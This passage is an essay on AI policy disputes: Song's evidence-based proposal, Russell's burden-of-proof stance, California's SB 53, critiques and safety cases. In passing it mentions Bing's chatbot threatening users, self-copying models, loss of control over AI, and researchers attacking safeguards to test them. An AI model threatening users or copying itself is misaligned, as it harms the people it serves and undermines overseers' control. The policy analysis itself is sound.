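Dawn Song helped to lead the main alternative. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) accepted that AI might soon become much more dangerous, but thought scientists understood the risks too poorly to support sweeping laws. They argued that "highly committal policy" should require evidence of risk that met "a high evidentiary standard", because a law might otherwise do more harm than good.

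Song's Berkeley colleague Ion Stoica was another author, as was Emma Pierson, who has since joined CHAI's faculty. The group asked governments and researchers to do five things:

1. Study the risks, and in particular the "marginal risk", which is what AI adds to the danger from existing tools such as search engines.
2. Make AI development more transparent, perhaps with a register of capable models.
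3. Set up an early warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of real harm.
4. Develop safer kinds of AI, and strengthen society's defences, such as the security of ordinary computers.
5. Bring together a divided research community.

The group also wanted researchers and policymakers to draw up a blueprint that matched possible events to responses. They could agree, for instance, on what a government should do if a model became able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, even if they disagreed about how likely that was.

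This advice suits researchers who build benchmarks. For instance, a CyberGym score could serve as one of the blueprint's triggers. Marginal risk is harder to measure because someone also has to find out what an attacker could do without the model.

Bommasani and colleagues published their proposal on 24 September 2024, during a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Russell signed a letter supporting the bill, and a lobbying organisation linked to the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Hendrycks and Song thus gave different advice about regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill five days after the proposal appeared, arguing in part that regulation should rest on empirical evidence.

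Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society, was one of the group's three leaders. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, independent evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. In September Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. The law does not require developers to prove that a model is safe or get permission before releasing it. California's approach is therefore much closer to Song's than to Russell's.

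By then Song's group, which Chayes had joined, was making more specific proposals. It wanted governments to encourage testing before release and to require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public. It also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, because many companies' terms of service forbid the attacks that researchers use to test a model's safeguards.

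Steinhardt and his Transluce co-founder argued that AI companies could not be the main judges of their own products' safety because they had commercial conflicts of interest. They wanted outsiders to be able to use the testing tools and experts to check how well the tools worked. A government could require such tests under either Russell's approach or Song's, but someone would still have to decide what should happen if the tests found nothing.

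### The burden of proof

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. They have a test that catches nine out of ten dangerous models and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1%. If the law requires the developer to show that the risk is below 0.1%, the company cannot release the model. If the law instead requires the government to show that the model is probably dangerous, the company can release it. It could even have done so without the test, since 10% was already far below 50%.

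Under the second rule, a company has little reason to look for danger, because a bad result could only hinder it. Song's group wants disclosure and outside testing partly because companies keep so much information private. Russell's rule gives the company a reason to produce the evidence itself, but also a reason to choose easy tests.

One objection to Russell's rule is that nobody may be able to satisfy it. If a system has run for n years without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n a year. Russell thinks people would accept an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year. Showing by testing alone that a system meets that standard would take about 300 million years of operation without a failure. A developer would instead need a convincing argument based on how the system works, and nobody has one for a large language model. Russell told the Senate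 that researchers could not yet write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten humanity's existence.

He accepts that companies should therefore not release a system they cannot show to be safe. This is consistent, but for the most capable models it amounts to a ban of unknown length, and people should judge it as one. He also compares companies that complain about the burden of regulation with restaurants. A new restaurant in the United States needs about ten permits, yet some 50,000 open every year. The comparison shows that licensing need not stop an industry from growing, but restaurant owners know how to pass a kitchen inspection, whereas AI developers do not know how to show that a model will stay under control.

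Russell's red lines are a more practical answer, because a rule against models that copy themselves does not require a complete theory of safety. He acknowledged that a system could obey all such rules and still do harm, but thought they would push developers to make their systems more predictable. Applying the rules before release would take good tests and some understanding of the model's internal workings, so Russell's policy would depend on the kind of research that Song and Steinhardt do.

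In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) objected to waiting for evidence because it may arrive too late, and they directed this objection at Song's group in particular. Hadfield-Menell had led CHAI's founding papers, and the three thanked Song, among others, for discussions.

They argued that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are familiar and easy to measure. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and nine successes alone cannot rule out a failure rate of one in four. Companies also decide what to reveal. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Tobacco and oil companies had spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation.

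Casper and colleagues did not claim that Song's group was doing the same, but they pointed out that five of its 17 authors had not disclosed their ties to companies. The five included Stoica, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Anyscale, but not Song. Stoica and other authors disclosed such ties when the group published its more specific proposals in 2025.

The most useful part of the criticism distinguishes "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by making them document their work. Casper and colleagues agreed that poor evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but argued that it is a reason not to delay process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They listed 15 measures that governments could take immediately, including registration, outside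 risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place and the United States had one.

Song's group could fairly reply that it supported transparency too. Its 2025 proposals moved closer to its critics', and the group acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction. It said policymakers should not stand idle, and should use policy to gather evidence faster.

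This settles most of the argument about disclosure, but it does not help with a harm that gives no warning. An early warning system works well if models become dangerous gradually and the tests detect the change. If the first clear evidence is an irreversible disaster, a blueprint of responses is useless. The two sides partly disagree about which situation is more likely, and current tests cannot show which side is right.

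### What Russell and Song both signed

Russell and Song had already agreed on a detailed programme in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). Their co-authors included Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan of CHAI and Trevor Darrell, another Berkeley professor. *Science* published the final version in May 2024, four months before Song's proposal on evidence.

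The paper "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of control over AI. Only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and the paper called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This research would include robustness, interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, all of which Berkeley's empirical groups study.

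They also wanted governments to give outside auditors full access to frontier models from the start of development, including permission to inspect a model's internals and retrain it. Steinhardt's laboratory had no such access when it tested o3. They said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. Until such rules existed, they wanted companies to make "if-then" commitments, which set out the safety measures a company would take if a model gained a particular dangerous ability.

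They sided with Russell on the burden of proof. Frontier developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are within acceptable limits. A safety case is less strict than a mathematical proof because it can rest on test results as well as theory, but its claims must be specific enough that others could disprove them. It is easier to make for a weak model than for a powerful one, so people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still support the requirement.

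| Question | Russell's 2023 testimony | Bommasani and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to show what? | The provider, that its system meets safety criteria | Supporters of a sweeping law, that the risk is real | The developer, that the risks are acceptable |
| What can tests do? | Catch unacceptable behaviour, but not establish safety | Give early warning | Reveal dangerous abilities, but not rule them out |
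| When should strict rules apply? | Before release | When the evidence is strong enough | Automatically, when AI reaches set levels of ability |

Song's two positions conflict less than they appear to, because one concerns the evidence a government needs before it passes a law and the other concerns what a developer must show once the law applies. A legislature could study the evidence and then decide to put the burden of proof on developers. The blueprint of responses in Song's proposal also resembles the automatic triggers that she and Russell had both supported.

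The two documents still differ in emphasis. Bengio and colleagues thought being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, while Bommasani and colleagues worried more about legislating too early. Russell has firmly sided with Bengio and colleagues. In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), the press release for the *Science* article, he called it "utterly reckless" to make AI more capable before anyone understands how to make it safe.

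A 2026 bill in the US Congress combines parts of both approaches. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes the proposal, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The government would license private organisations to check the most powerful models, and developers would have to submit to these checks, as Song and Steinhardt would want. If a checker found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could try to block it, but would have to persuade a court. According to the article, Transluce is among the few small groups doing the strongest independent testing, but nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a system safe.
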